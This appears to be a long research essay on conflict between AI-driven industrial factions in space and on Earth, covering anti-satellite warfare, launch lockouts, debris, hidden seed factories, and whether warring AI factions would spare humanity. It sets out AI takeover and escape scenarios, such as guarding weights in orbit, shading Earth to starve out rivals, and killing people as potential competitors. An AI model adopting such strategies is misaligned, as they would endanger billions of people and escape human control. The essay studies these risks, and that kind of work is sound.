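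Recent fighting suggests that satellites can help an enemy find targets on Earth. In March 2026, an Iranian missile attack destroyed an American radar aircraft at a base in Saudi Arabia. *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (Arms Control Association, 2026) cites a CNN report that Russia had given Iran satellite intelligence beforehand.

On 14 September 2026 the US admitted for the first time that it keeps weapons in orbit. AP (2026) reported that officials did not say what the weapons were or how they worked. *The tragedy of the orbital commons* (Salter, 2026) quotes a military statement that mentions destroying targets as well as disrupting them. The head of US Space Command said the same week that American forces still had a long way to go in targeting enemy spacecraft. China, Russia and the US have all shown that they can destroy satellites with missiles from the ground. The Arms Control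 Association thinks all three probably also have craft that can approach and interfere with other satellites.

### Why critics think orbit is exposed

Bleddyn Bowen's *War in Space* (2020) compares Earth orbit to a coastline rather than a hilltop, because missiles, lasers and jammers on the ground can reach satellites much as guns on land can reach ships near a hostile shore. Bowen sees satellites mainly as infrastructure for forces on Earth, so controlling orbit does not give control of the planet.

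Daniel Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) counts ballistic missiles as space weapons, because they fly through space, and argues that military expansion into space has made nuclear war more likely. He warns that anyone who learned to steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. He also worries that Dolman's plan might work, since a state that controlled orbit could rule everyone else without restraint.

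Satellites also have little cover. An enemy that has seen one can calculate its position for days ahead, unless the satellite burns propellant to change course. But tracking objects in space is hard, as the venture capital firm a16z points out, so a small, quiet satellite might escape notice. A large computer could not, because a one-megawatt orbital data centre would have about 9,000 square metres of solar array and radiator, which would glow in infrared against a cold sky. These surfaces would also be so thin that almost anything that hit them would go through.

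A faction can partly protect itself in space by having many satellites. Gupta and Reddie (2023) argue in *Proliferate, Don’t Obliterate* that anti-satellite weapons lose much of their value against an owner who has many satellites and can replace them quickly. Salter reports that about 15,900 working satellites now orbit Earth, some 11,000 of which belong to SpaceX's Starlink. But the replacements come from the ground. Defense One, which published Novelly's *US military has ‘on-orbit’ space weapons, Air Force Secretary reveals* (2026), also carried a warning from the research institute RAND that the US may lack the engineers to rebuild its space assets in a future war. A machine faction would have plenty of engineers, but it would still struggle to replace its satellites if it had lost its launch pads.

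A faction might still prefer to guard its AI models in orbit. According to Forethought, Parrack and Davidson discussed whether a model's weights, the numbers that define it, might be safer from theft there even as the hardware became easier to destroy. An enemy can seize a building on the ground and copy the weights stored inside, but capturing a satellite intact is much harder than destroying it.

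### What the gravity well does for an attacker

An attacker in orbit has to spend propellant to bring an object down on an enemy, because anything released from a satellite keeps orbiting beside it. An object that falls from very far away reaches the top of the atmosphere with up to 63 megajoules per kilogram, about 15 times the energy in the same weight of TNT. The air absorbs most of that energy if the object is small, and if the object came from Earth, its owner had to supply the energy at launch. Nuclear warheads release tens of thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as a falling object, and missiles can already carry them between continents in about half an hour.

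Material from the Moon needs less energy to launch because the Moon's gravity well is shallow. But it takes days to arrive, and the defender can see it the whole way.

In low orbit, the gravity well favors an attacker below. A missile from the ground only has to reach a satellite's height, because the satellite's own speed makes the collision destructive. The table compares the ideal energy needed to reach that height with the energy needed to put the satellite in orbit.

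| Height of orbit | To reach that height | To orbit there | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 3.7 MJ/kg | 33 MJ/kg | 11% |
| 1,000 km | 8.5 MJ/kg | 35 MJ/kg | 24% |
| 36,000 km | 53 MJ/kg | 58 MJ/kg | 92% |

To hit a satellite at 400 kilometres, an attacker needs a ninth of the energy per kilogram that the owner used to put it in orbit. At 36,000 kilometres, where satellites keep pace with Earth's rotation, the attacker needs almost as much energy per kilogram as the owner did, and the missile takes hours to arrive. The low orbits that are cheapest for data centres are therefore the hardest to defend.

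### Debris harms satellites far more than launches

Destroying a satellite scatters fragments that can destroy other satellites. Salter reports that when China blew up one of its own weather satellites in 2007, it produced 3,534 fragments large enough to catalogue, about 2,300 of which are still in orbit. Air resistance removes debris within days at 200 kilometres but takes centuries at 800 kilometres and above, where part of Starmind would fly. In the worst case, called Kessler syndrome, fragments cause collisions faster than they fall out of orbit.

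This would not trap a faction on Earth, according to Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025). A rocket leaving Earth spends about 500 seconds crossing the crowded region and exposes about 100 square metres to debris. At today's rate of lethal hits, roughly 10⁻¹¹ per square metre per second, the expected number is

10⁻¹¹ × 100 × 500 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one lost rocket in two million launches. A satellite stays in the same region for years.

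| Amount of debris | Lethal hits per satellite per year | Lethal hits per launch |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
| After Kessler syndrome, pessimistic case | 2 | 0.005 |
| The same with 50 times the mass | 100 | 0.25 |

In the last case, 78 percent of rockets would still get through, so each successful launch would cost at least 28 percent more. A satellite would survive for less than four days on average.

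A faction that spread debris deliberately could do more damage. If debris hit each rocket ten times on average, a rival would need about 15,000 launches for a good chance that even one succeeded. Forethought estimates that this would take about 6,000 tonnes of debris, but it converts kilograms to tonnes incorrectly. Its formula actually gives about 59,000 tonnes, which is as much as the world would launch in 20 years at the present rate. This figure assumes fragments of the most damaging size and rockets without shields. Forethought expects the real amount to be 10 to 1,000 times larger, and thinks shielding could protect rockets even from heavy debris. The faction would also lose its own satellites. Debris is therefore most useful to a side that has little in orbit, and it pushes everyone else either back to the ground or much further out.

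### Locking rivals out of space

Shooting down rockets is more promising than filling orbit with fragments. Forethought's podcast *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (10 November 2026) covers how the US might do this. It suggests that SpaceX could give the country around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying regularly.

The US could plausibly reach that share. Everyone except SpaceX launches at most 600 tonnes a year in total. If that total did not grow, the US would reach 99 percent with about 600 Starship flights of 100 tonnes a year, fewer than two a day. SpaceX caught a returning upper stage in November, which Aviation Week's *The Space Launch Bottleneck* (2026) calls momentous. David's *Space Launch* (2026) reports that US policy since August aims for more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. The US share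 would fall quickly if China built its own reusable heavy rocket.

The weapon would be the space-based interceptor, a small craft that waits in orbit and rams a rocket while its engines are still burning. The idea dates from a 1961 US Air Force programme (FPRI, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026) and has returned in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence. An interceptor in low orbit is over any one launch site only briefly. If each could cover 1 percent of the globe at a time, a faction would need at least 100 in orbit to keep one within reach of a site, and 1,000 to stop ten rockets launched together. Golden Dome could therefore need thousands of interceptors (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026).

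Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that a system to stop launches from today's fixed sites would cost $150 to $390 billion, or $0.6 to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. They also consider a peaceful lockout, in which the leader takes the best orbits and lunar sites first. That would make a rival's $1 trillion space programme only 5 to 7 percent more expensive. The extra expense would delay a faction that doubled its industry every year by about a month.

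Others doubt that interceptors would work at all. Lamb and Grego's *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026) rejects the whole programme. Even its official aims are limited to stopping attacks on the country's leadership and attacks by rogue states, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). But stopping cargo rockets is easier than stopping nuclear missiles, because heavy rockets burn for longer, leave from a few well-known places and carry no decoys, and one that gets through does not destroy a city.

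Keeping a rival's seed factory on the ground might not decide the race to build industry in space. If a faction does this while its own industry in space doubles ten times, it will have about a thousand times as much as the rival when the rival's seed arrives. To gain that lead, it must keep the rival on the ground for ten months if each doubling takes a month, but for ten years if each takes a year.

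Rivals would not wait quietly for it to take effect. Stone and colleagues expect them to launch many rockets at once, shoot down the interceptors or threaten war on Earth, and the podcast adds jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. They could also act before the system was complete. China or Russia might forbid armed satellites to pass over its territory and threaten to shoot them down, in a scenario from CSIS's *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?*

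Strikes on launch sites look like the hardest of these to counter. The leader's pads are as fixed and visible as anyone's, and its interceptors need steady replacement. A faction with no space rockets could still destroy the pads with ordinary missiles. If each side can stop the other's launches, neither can leave, and they have only Earth to fight over.

Parrack expects the US to build the ability to lock others out of space but not use it. One danger is that a shield of interceptors might also stop nuclear missiles, so a rival could feel pressed to strike before the shield was ready. Stone and colleagues give a 5 percent chance that a lock-out would let the leader dominate everyone else. They give an 85 percent chance of a large lead in space that a well-resourced rival could still close, and a 10 percent chance that the balance in space would mirror the one on Earth. These estimates are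 about states, and faster industrial growth would raise the 5 percent estimate.

Parrack and Davidson also asked whether a lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. The crossover model gives a rough answer. Suppose one faction gets two-thirds of Earth's land, enough for about 4 PW of solar power, while its rival gets the remaining third and sole access to space. The rival's industry in space would need 32 doublings to reach 4 PW from a 100-tonne seed, or 22 from a shipment of 100,000 tonnes. Solar panels would fill the land on Earth after about eight doublings, so the rival would have to hold out on the ground for another 14 to 24 against an enemy twice its size. A well-defended faction might manage that at a doubling a month, which would take one to two years, but at a doubling a year it would take 14 to 24 years. Space could help sooner only if surveillance and weapons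 in orbit protected the faction's territory on Earth.

### Air, rock and deep water

Earth's great military asset is its mass, which provides shielding that a faction doesn't have to launch. Every square metre of ground has about 10 tonnes of air above it, which burns up small debris and stops as much radiation as 10 metres of water would. Protecting a 10-metre cube-shaped module in orbit equally well would take about 6,200 tonnes of material, or two years of the world's launches. In 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific disabled six satellites. People and machines on the ground below were safe from its radiation, although the electromagnetic pulse from such a blast can damage power grids.

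Rock protects against direct attack, and deep water hides what is in it, because light and most radio waves travel only a short way through water. Both rock and water can also store heat. A one-megawatt data centre could run for a day by warming 2,000 tonnes of water by 10 °C, without releasing any heat that an enemy could detect. That is less water than an Olympic swimming pool holds, but launching it into space would use two-thirds of the world's yearly launch capacity.

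Hidden machines get no sunlight, so they need reactors, stored fuel or a cable to the surface, and it is hard for them to send messages without giving away their position. A faction could bury its command computers, its designs, some weapons and a seed factory, but not an economy, because smelters, mines and ports are large, hot and fixed in place. Binder's solar film is as flimsy as anything in orbit. Its main protection is its size, since one explosion destroys only a little of it, but its power lines are easier to cut.

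A faction on Earth is also vulnerable because every rival there is within half an hour's missile flight, and some might be just across a border. So cover on Earth can keep a faction alive, but it does much less to help it keep growing. A faction with enough resources would presumably put copies of itself both on Earth and in space. With a copy safe in space, it would have less to lose from a war that ruined the surface, so the threat of nuclear retaliation would restrain it less.

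### How far away is far enough?

Distance protects a faction mainly by giving it time. The defender can keep building while an attacking fleet travels, but the fleet arrives with roughly the strength it had when it left. The table shows how much a defender's industry would grow while an attacker travelled from Earth by an ordinary, fuel-saving route.

| Defender's position | Signal delay | Journey | Growth, doubling every year | Growth, doubling every month |
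|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | under 0.01 s | minutes | none | none |
| Moon | 1.3 s | 3 days | under 1% | 7% |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 8 months | 1.6 times | 256 times |
| Asteroid belt | 15 to 30 minutes | 15 months | 2.4 times | 33,000 times |

The Moon is too close for travel time to protect a faction there. Mars gives little safety to a faction that doubles once a year, because enemies on Earth could have hundreds of times its industry. With monthly doubling, growth during an attacker's journey would nearly cancel the 300-to-one disadvantage that a 19 TW space industry would face against a fully built-up Earth. That growth would not save a newly landed seed, whose enemies would be millions of times stronger. Better engines would shorten every journey in the table.

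A laser beam fired from Earth would reach Mars in minutes, but it would spread as it travelled. A beam from a 10-metre mirror would be about 90 metres wide at the Moon and at least 13 kilometres wide at Mars, so its heating effect would be thousands of times weaker at Mars than at the Moon.

A faction that still imports its chips from Earth remains vulnerable there, however far away it moves. Its safety stops depending on Earth only when the faction can make everything it needs and has outgrown anything a rival could build there. In the crossover model, a 100-tonne seed would have about 100 times the solar power of Earth's land after 39 or 40 doublings. That would take nearly 40 years at one doubling a year, or a little over three years at one a month.

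### Holding Earth only to deny it to a rival

Towards the end of that period, Earth would be worth more to the leading faction's enemies than to the faction itself. Three doublings after its industry in space had matched everything that sunlight on land could power, holding all that land would add only an eighth to what it had. But a rival that held the planet would have a secure base, an eighth of the leader's power and its own way to reach space. The leader would then want Earth only to deny it to others. A faction that was losing on the ground and had already moved what it valued off Earth could reach this point much earlier.

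Denying Earth to rivals would disrupt the planet less than converting it to industrial use. The leading faction has no use for the fields or the sea, and it could leave people alone as long as nobody launched rockets, made advanced chips or built up heavy industry. Interceptors might enforce the launch ban using a small share of such a large faction's resources. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that a few states, and perhaps even non-state groups, could gain this kind of control over access to space. Such a blockade would be far better for people on Earth than living under 6 PW of solar panels.

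Enforcing limits on industry would be harder on people. A rival's 100-tonne seed, hidden in a mine, would need about two years to match humanity's present energy use, even if it doubled every month. It would have to spread across open ground long before then, so the leading faction could watch from orbit and destroy whatever grew. But a city's new solar farm or steelworks might look much like a rival's from orbit. A cautious leader would bomb both, which could keep human industry below the level needed to feed and warm eight billion people.

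The worst case for people on Earth is a leading faction that cannot search the rock and sea for its rivals, or does not want to commit forces to it. It could instead try to make the whole surface useless, for example by shading the planet from the Sun. Crops would fail within a season, but a rival's buried machines could run for years on a reactor cooled by cold ocean water.

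## Does war make sparing Earth expensive?

A leader that shaded the planet to starve out hidden rivals would be sacrificing eight billion lives to avoid a search. Writers on AI have argued for years about whether powerful AIs would make even a tiny sacrifice to keep Earth habitable. Most of that argument assumes that one AI, or one group of AIs, has already won. Both sides mostly agree that the sacrifice would then be tiny, but they disagree about whether any AI would make it.

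### A small cost still needs a reason

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the idea that AI systems will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He calculates that an AI would give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its income by letting sunlight through to Earth. That is the same share as $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault can afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't do it unless he wants to.

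Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to be able to buy the sunlight either. Comparative advantage means that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently. But the weaker party may still earn too little to live on, as happened to horses when cars replaced them.

Commenters objected that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, but Yudkowsky's point is only that a donor with no interest in a particular cause is unlikely to pick it from billions of others. A better objection is that humanity is not a random cause, because people already exist, they built the AI, and they would be asking to keep something they have.

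Paul Christiano makes the strongest case that an AI might give up resources to spare Earth. A trillionth of world output is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, honouring gods that most of them doubt, and other odd goals. He thinks AI systems could easily end up with some slight concern for the civilisation that made them. Yudkowsky agrees, in the *Transcript* of a podcast question session, that caring very slightly would be enough, but he thinks it is as hard to build into an AI as caring completely.

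Nate Soares adds that an indifferent AI would have a reason to kill people because they might build a second AI to compete with it. Carl Shulman replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human for not much more power than the human body uses. On his figures, guarding people would take little power in peacetime, but a faction at war might have better uses for tens of billions of guards.

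Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from an AI takeover, guesses that one would kill about half of all people, and gives a 25 percent chance of extinction. Christiano also puts the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent. These are guesses about motives, which can't be settled with physics, but physics can be used to estimate how much a faction would give up by sparing Earth.

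### Shade and heat from a Dyson swarm

Soares expects Earth to freeze once an AI has surrounded the Sun with collectors. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that infrared from the collectors would cook the planet unless someone aimed it carefully. Neither need happen if the collectors orbit closer to the Sun than Earth does. They must eventually give off nearly all the energy they catch, so Earth would receive about as much energy as it does now, but as infrared. Plants cannot photosynthesise with infrared, so they would die whatever the temperature.

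Leaving a hole is awkward because collectors near the Sun orbit faster than Earth does and would keep drifting across it. Each one could instead turn edge-on while it passed in front. The hole also has to be much wider than Earth, because sunlight reaches the planet from the whole face of the Sun. At Mercury's average distance its radius would be about 427,000 kilometres, and the share of sunlight passing through it would be

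(4.27 × 10⁵ km)² ÷ (4 × (5.83 × 10⁷ km)²) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵

That is one part in 75,000, or about 30,000 times Yudkowsky's figure. Other collectors further out could catch most of the light that missed Earth, which would bring the loss back down.

A swarm beyond Earth's orbit would let sunlight in but radiate heat back at the planet. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) finds that only a structure extending beyond Earth's orbit could allow life to persist. A complete swarm close to that orbit would warm Earth by 140 °C, according to Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?*. A partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun would catch 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C, but it would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, nearly twice the mass of the Moon. Collectors at that distance also need 4.5 times as much area for each watt as collectors at Earth's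 distance, so a faction in a hurry would build closer to the Sun.

None of this affects a war over Earth. A swarm that caught 1 percent of the Sun's light would have 600 million times the power of a fully built-up land surface, so a faction that had built up all the land would still need to double its power 29 times to match it. Any faction that could dim the Sun noticeably would have outgrown its rivals on the ground long before.

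### A month's delay, measured in galaxies

Christiano thinks the damage that rapid industrial growth does to Earth's climate is much more likely to kill people than a Dyson swarm is. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI by "more like a month than a year". Greenblatt guesses the delay would be under a month, and is more confident that it would be under a year. Christiano puts the gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of all the resources an AI could reach.

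Delay costs resources because space is expanding, and distant galaxies are passing out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that anything leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That distance shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

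3 × 1 ÷ (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to 5 billion. He counts about 20 billion galaxies within reach, of which three slip away each year. Slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies but lose nearly the same proportion of them.

A month's delay therefore loses one part in 66 billion. Losing a billionth would take more than five years of delay, and losing a trillionth would take about two days. Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates of the loss follow from their guesses about the delay, so only those guesses are in doubt.

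The loss could be even smaller, because galaxies become permanently unreachable only if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025), and Ord notes some evidence against the standard cosmological model, which predicts that it will. But a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or at least ten billion stars, and Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably call that a lot to give up for creatures an AI cares nothing about. Ord would accept a year's delay if it improved the chance of success by one part in 5 billion. An indifferent AI could use the same reasoning to kill people who posed even that small a threat.

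Greenblatt also makes an exception for impatient AI systems. If an AI would lose more than a millionth of what it valued by waiting a month, a slight concern for people might not be enough to save them.

### What a few days are worth to a rival

This changes when there are two factions. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano points out that society as a whole gains almost nothing in the long run by going a couple of days faster, but a single actor that does so may take a much larger share from the others. He considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Greenblatt's exception for AI systems in an industrial race depends on the same mechanism.

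If one of two equal factions falls *d* days behind by sparing Earth, and industry doubles every *T* days, its rival ends up 2^(*d*/*T*) times as large.

| Delay | Doubling time | Rival's size compared with the sparing faction | Sparing faction's share of their total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 year | 1.006 times | 49.9% |
| 3 days | 30 days | 1.07 times | 48% |
| 3 days | 10 days | 1.23 times | 45% |
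| 30 days | 1 year | 1.06 times | 48.6% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 2 times | 33% |
| 30 days | 10 days | 8 times | 11% |

If industry doubles every 30 days, a faction that falls a month behind by sparing Earth loses a sixth of everything the two factions own. That is about ten billion times what an AI without rivals would lose from the same delay.

The bottom rows probably overstate the danger, because the 30-day delay would shrink as industry grew faster. Much of the delay is time spent building shelters or rerouting construction, and factories that double every ten days would do that work faster. If every task sped up equally, the delay would be the same fraction of a doubling time, and the gap would be the same in the fast case as in the slow one. But persuading and moving eight billion people would not speed up as much. So the gap created by sparing people in a fast war lies somewhere between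 those in the yearly rows and the ten-day rows.

### When a small lead wins

A faction with 7 percent more industry does not automatically win. Under steady growth, its lead stays at 7 percent until one side attacks.

Under accelerating growth the lead widens, as Davidson argues in Forethought's essay on economic dominance. He models countries whose output follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

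where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. Here growth speeds up as output rises, so whoever starts larger also grows faster. For two factions on the same path, one simply trails the other by a fixed number of days, and each of those days comes to contain more growth. Take a faction that loses 30 days while industry doubles once a year. Its rival is at first only 6 percent larger. If both later speed up to one doubling every two weeks, roughly the limit Binder calculated for solar-powered industry, the faction is still 30 days behind, and the rival is now 4.4 times as large.

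Davidson sees several ways this can fail. Factions that trade grow as a single bloc, so a leader needs more than half of all output to outgrow everyone else combined. He finds copying the most convincing objection. A faction that steals its rival's designs can grow as fast as the rival does, so the gap between them stays the same or narrows. Copying helps least when the faction is short of factories rather than knowledge.

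Whether an industrial lead becomes a victory depends on the fighting. In a simple model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, a side's strength is the quality of its weapons times the square of their number, because a larger force both fires more and spreads the enemy's fire more thinly. If the weapons are equally good, a side with 7 percent more of them wipes out the other side and keeps 36 percent of its own weapons, while a side with twice as many keeps 87 percent.

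In the same model, if each defending weapon is worth three attacking ones, the attacker needs √3 (about 1.7) times as many weapons as the defender. Neither the three-day delays in the table nor a month's delay at one doubling a year produces a gap that large. Real forces are also spread out or hidden, which favours the defender further.

Deterrence weakens the link even more. A faction that can still destroy most of its enemy's industry after being attacked does not need as much industry as that enemy. Mutual deterrence would therefore make sparing Earth much less of a military disadvantage, but it depends on each side's weapons surviving a first strike. They might not survive if the enemy had eight times as much industry and had used it to find them.

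### How much of Earth to spare

Sparing Earth can mean anything from storing people's minds to leaving every forest standing, and the resources needed vary accordingly. Greenblatt thinks that scanning people's brains and running them as software (uploading) might take around a trillionth of long-run resources. Nobody knows how to upload a person, and he counts it as death if the person would object even after thinking it over.

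Shelters would keep people physically alive while the planet changed around them. All human bodies together use only 0.8 TW, but growing food indoors takes far more energy than the food contains. If 2 percent of the electricity used for lighting ended up as food energy, feeding everyone would take 40 TW, about twice what humanity uses now.

A faction would lose much less by diverting power to food if it waited. If it diverted 40 TW when it had 300 TW, the output of panels covering 5 percent of the land, it would stay about 13 percent smaller than an equal rival that diverted nothing. If it waited until it had 6 PW, the gap would be 0.7 percent. It therefore has good reason to leave farms alone during the early doublings, when it barely needs the land, and to build shelters later. But people would have to trust it to build the shelters once their fields were gone.

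Keeping a region habitable would put a faction at little disadvantage at first. A faction that left a tenth of the land alone would fall behind only as its rival filled that tenth, and the rival would end up with 11 percent more solar power. But waste heat spreads across borders, so a protected region would eventually overheat with the rest of the planet unless the factions' combined waste heat stayed below the habitability limit.

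Keeping the whole biosphere would take more resources than keeping any part of it, but Greenblatt still expects it to take less than a billionth of long-run resources. One guess is that doing more of the growth in space would take less than three years, and probably less than one. In a war, the power a faction gives up on the ground matters more, because a rival that ignored the habitability limit could release 1.5 to 6 times as much heat as one that observed it.

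| What the faction keeps | Long-run cost without rivals | Possible advantage to a rival that spares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded minds | about 1 part in a trillion | 5%, for a two-day delay with monthly doubling |
| People in shelters | under 1 part in 66 billion | up to 2 times, for a month's delay with monthly doubling |
| A tenth of the land | no published estimate | 11%, once the rival has filled its land |
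| The whole biosphere | under 1 part in a billion | 1.5 to 6 times, near the heat limits |

These disadvantages do not all appear at the same time. Ignoring the heat limits gives a faction an advantage only after about eight doublings, so neither side has a reason to overheat the planet in a war that ends earlier. But a faction might have to move people in the first weeks if they live where it wants to build.

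Sparing people can also help a faction. Greenblatt suggests that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a time, and a faction that still had few robots would need those allies' labour. Christiano notes that a weak AI might instead find killing most people the easiest way to win. Both the need for allies and this incentive to kill weaken as the faction's own industry grows.

### Short wars and contented machines

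Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspects they disagree about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If that is easy, the war ends before anyone has time to build over Earth, and sparing the planet would take very little of the winner's resources, as it would in peacetime.

He could be right about the length of the war, and if so, competition would give factions little reason to convert the planet. People's survival would then depend on whether they lived through the fighting and whether the winner cared about them at all, which Soares doubts. But preparations for a short war could last years. Factions that expected a sudden, decisive clash would race to be ahead when it came, and a few days' delay would matter as much in that race as in an open war.

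Another objection is that AI systems might not want more resources. Noah Smith (2025), in *My thoughts on AI safety*, argues that an AI able to rewrite its own goals could make itself perfectly satisfied and would then have no use for unlimited land, water or energy. He adds, in the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, that people in rich countries have already shifted their spending from goods towards services. He suggests deliberately giving fairly capable AI systems the ability to rewrite their goals, so that they become idle and harmless.

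Yudkowsky thinks the market would eliminate such systems, because a company whose AI escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody would count it as a failure and build another. Greenblatt makes a similar point about AI systems that already hold power: if even some of them want to expand fast, they will, unless the others reach an agreement with them or fight them. *If Anyone Builds It* warns that even a satisfied AI might destroy people because they might threaten it.

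Rivalry brings back the demand for resources even if every faction is easy to satisfy. A faction content with one power station still has to defend it. If its rival doubles its weapons every month, the faction must do roughly the same or rely on a better defence. If each defending weapon were worth three attacking ones, it could hold out with about 60 percent of the rival's forces, but those forces would still have to double every month. The resources it needed would then depend on the most ambitious faction within reach, whatever it wanted for itself.

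This pressure need not remove every other value. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge describes the fear that competition will turn all AI systems into identical resource maximisers, then asks whether fierce competition in nature, such as among plankton for sunlight, really does this. A faction can spare resources for some kindness whenever its defences give it a margin. On the figures above, that margin would often cover shelters and small reserves, but seldom the whole biosphere once a rival was willing to overheat it.

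### Restraint that both sides could check

Almost all of the wartime disadvantage of sparing Earth disappears if both factions accept the same delay. Two equal factions each end up with about half of everything whether they both spare Earth or both destroy it. A month's delay reduces each share by only one part in 66 billion. If either faction even slightly preferred to keep people alive, it could give the other a tiny amount in return for agreeing.

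Such a bargain would protect people only if at least one party to it wanted Earth kept habitable. One commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that AI systems could agree to divide up the universe without including humanity in the talks. Another compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else.

Each side would also need to know that the other was keeping its word. Suppose a treaty caps industry on Earth and one faction secretly starts growing again at full speed. To keep its gain below 10 percent, the other must notice within

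log₂(1.1) × *T* ≈ 0.14 × *T*

That is 50 days if industry doubles every year, four days if it doubles every 30 days, and 33 hours if it doubles every ten days. Human inspectors could manage the slowest case. The two faster cases would need constant automatic monitoring and a response both sides prepared in advance.

Cheating on this scale would be hard to hide. If each faction had panels on a fifth of the world's land, a 10 percent gain would require another 3 million square kilometres, an area larger than Argentina. A faction could put reactors under the sea instead, but matching that gain would take about 120 TW. Cooling them with water that warms by 10 °C would require more than twice the flow of all the world's rivers. Satellites with infrared cameras could detect either one. They would be much less likely to find a buried seed factory, a stock of missiles or an improved AI model, so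 a treaty limiting only land and heat would be easier to check than one limiting weapons.

A faction planning to break the treaty would start by shooting down the satellites that monitor it. The two sides would therefore have to treat an attack on the satellites as a breach in itself, and keep aircraft, sensors at sea or inspectors on the ground as a backup.

Fast growth also makes promises harder to believe. A faction that expects to be twice as strong in a month may by then have no reason to honour today's bargain, and its rival may prefer to attack while the two are still equal. AI factions might try to reassure each other by opening their code to inspection, but that would reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and nobody could easily prove that the inspected code was the code controlling the weapons.

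Factions would settle more readily if each cared much less about gaining the second half of the solar system than about keeping the first. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose training AI systems to value resources this way, so that they would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Their proposal concerns AI systems that might otherwise rebel against people, but the same attitude would make a faction prefer a guaranteed share to a war. That attitude would have to survive whatever training the faction gave its successors.

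A third faction outside the treaty could undermine it by growing while its members held back. By Davidson's reasoning about trade, members with more than half of all industry could refuse to trade with the outsider and still outgrow it, as long as sparing Earth did not slow them by more than their lead. He also describes how such a bloc might break up: once 51 members out of 100 have outgrown the other 49, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, so members might hesitate to form the bloc.

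The factions may find it hardest to agree on who gives up what. A faction that holds a desert would give up little by leaving farmland alone, while one that holds the plains of northern India would give up a great deal. The two sides would also have to divide any limit on total waste heat between them. The larger faction would want shares based on present industry, and the smaller one would want an equal split.
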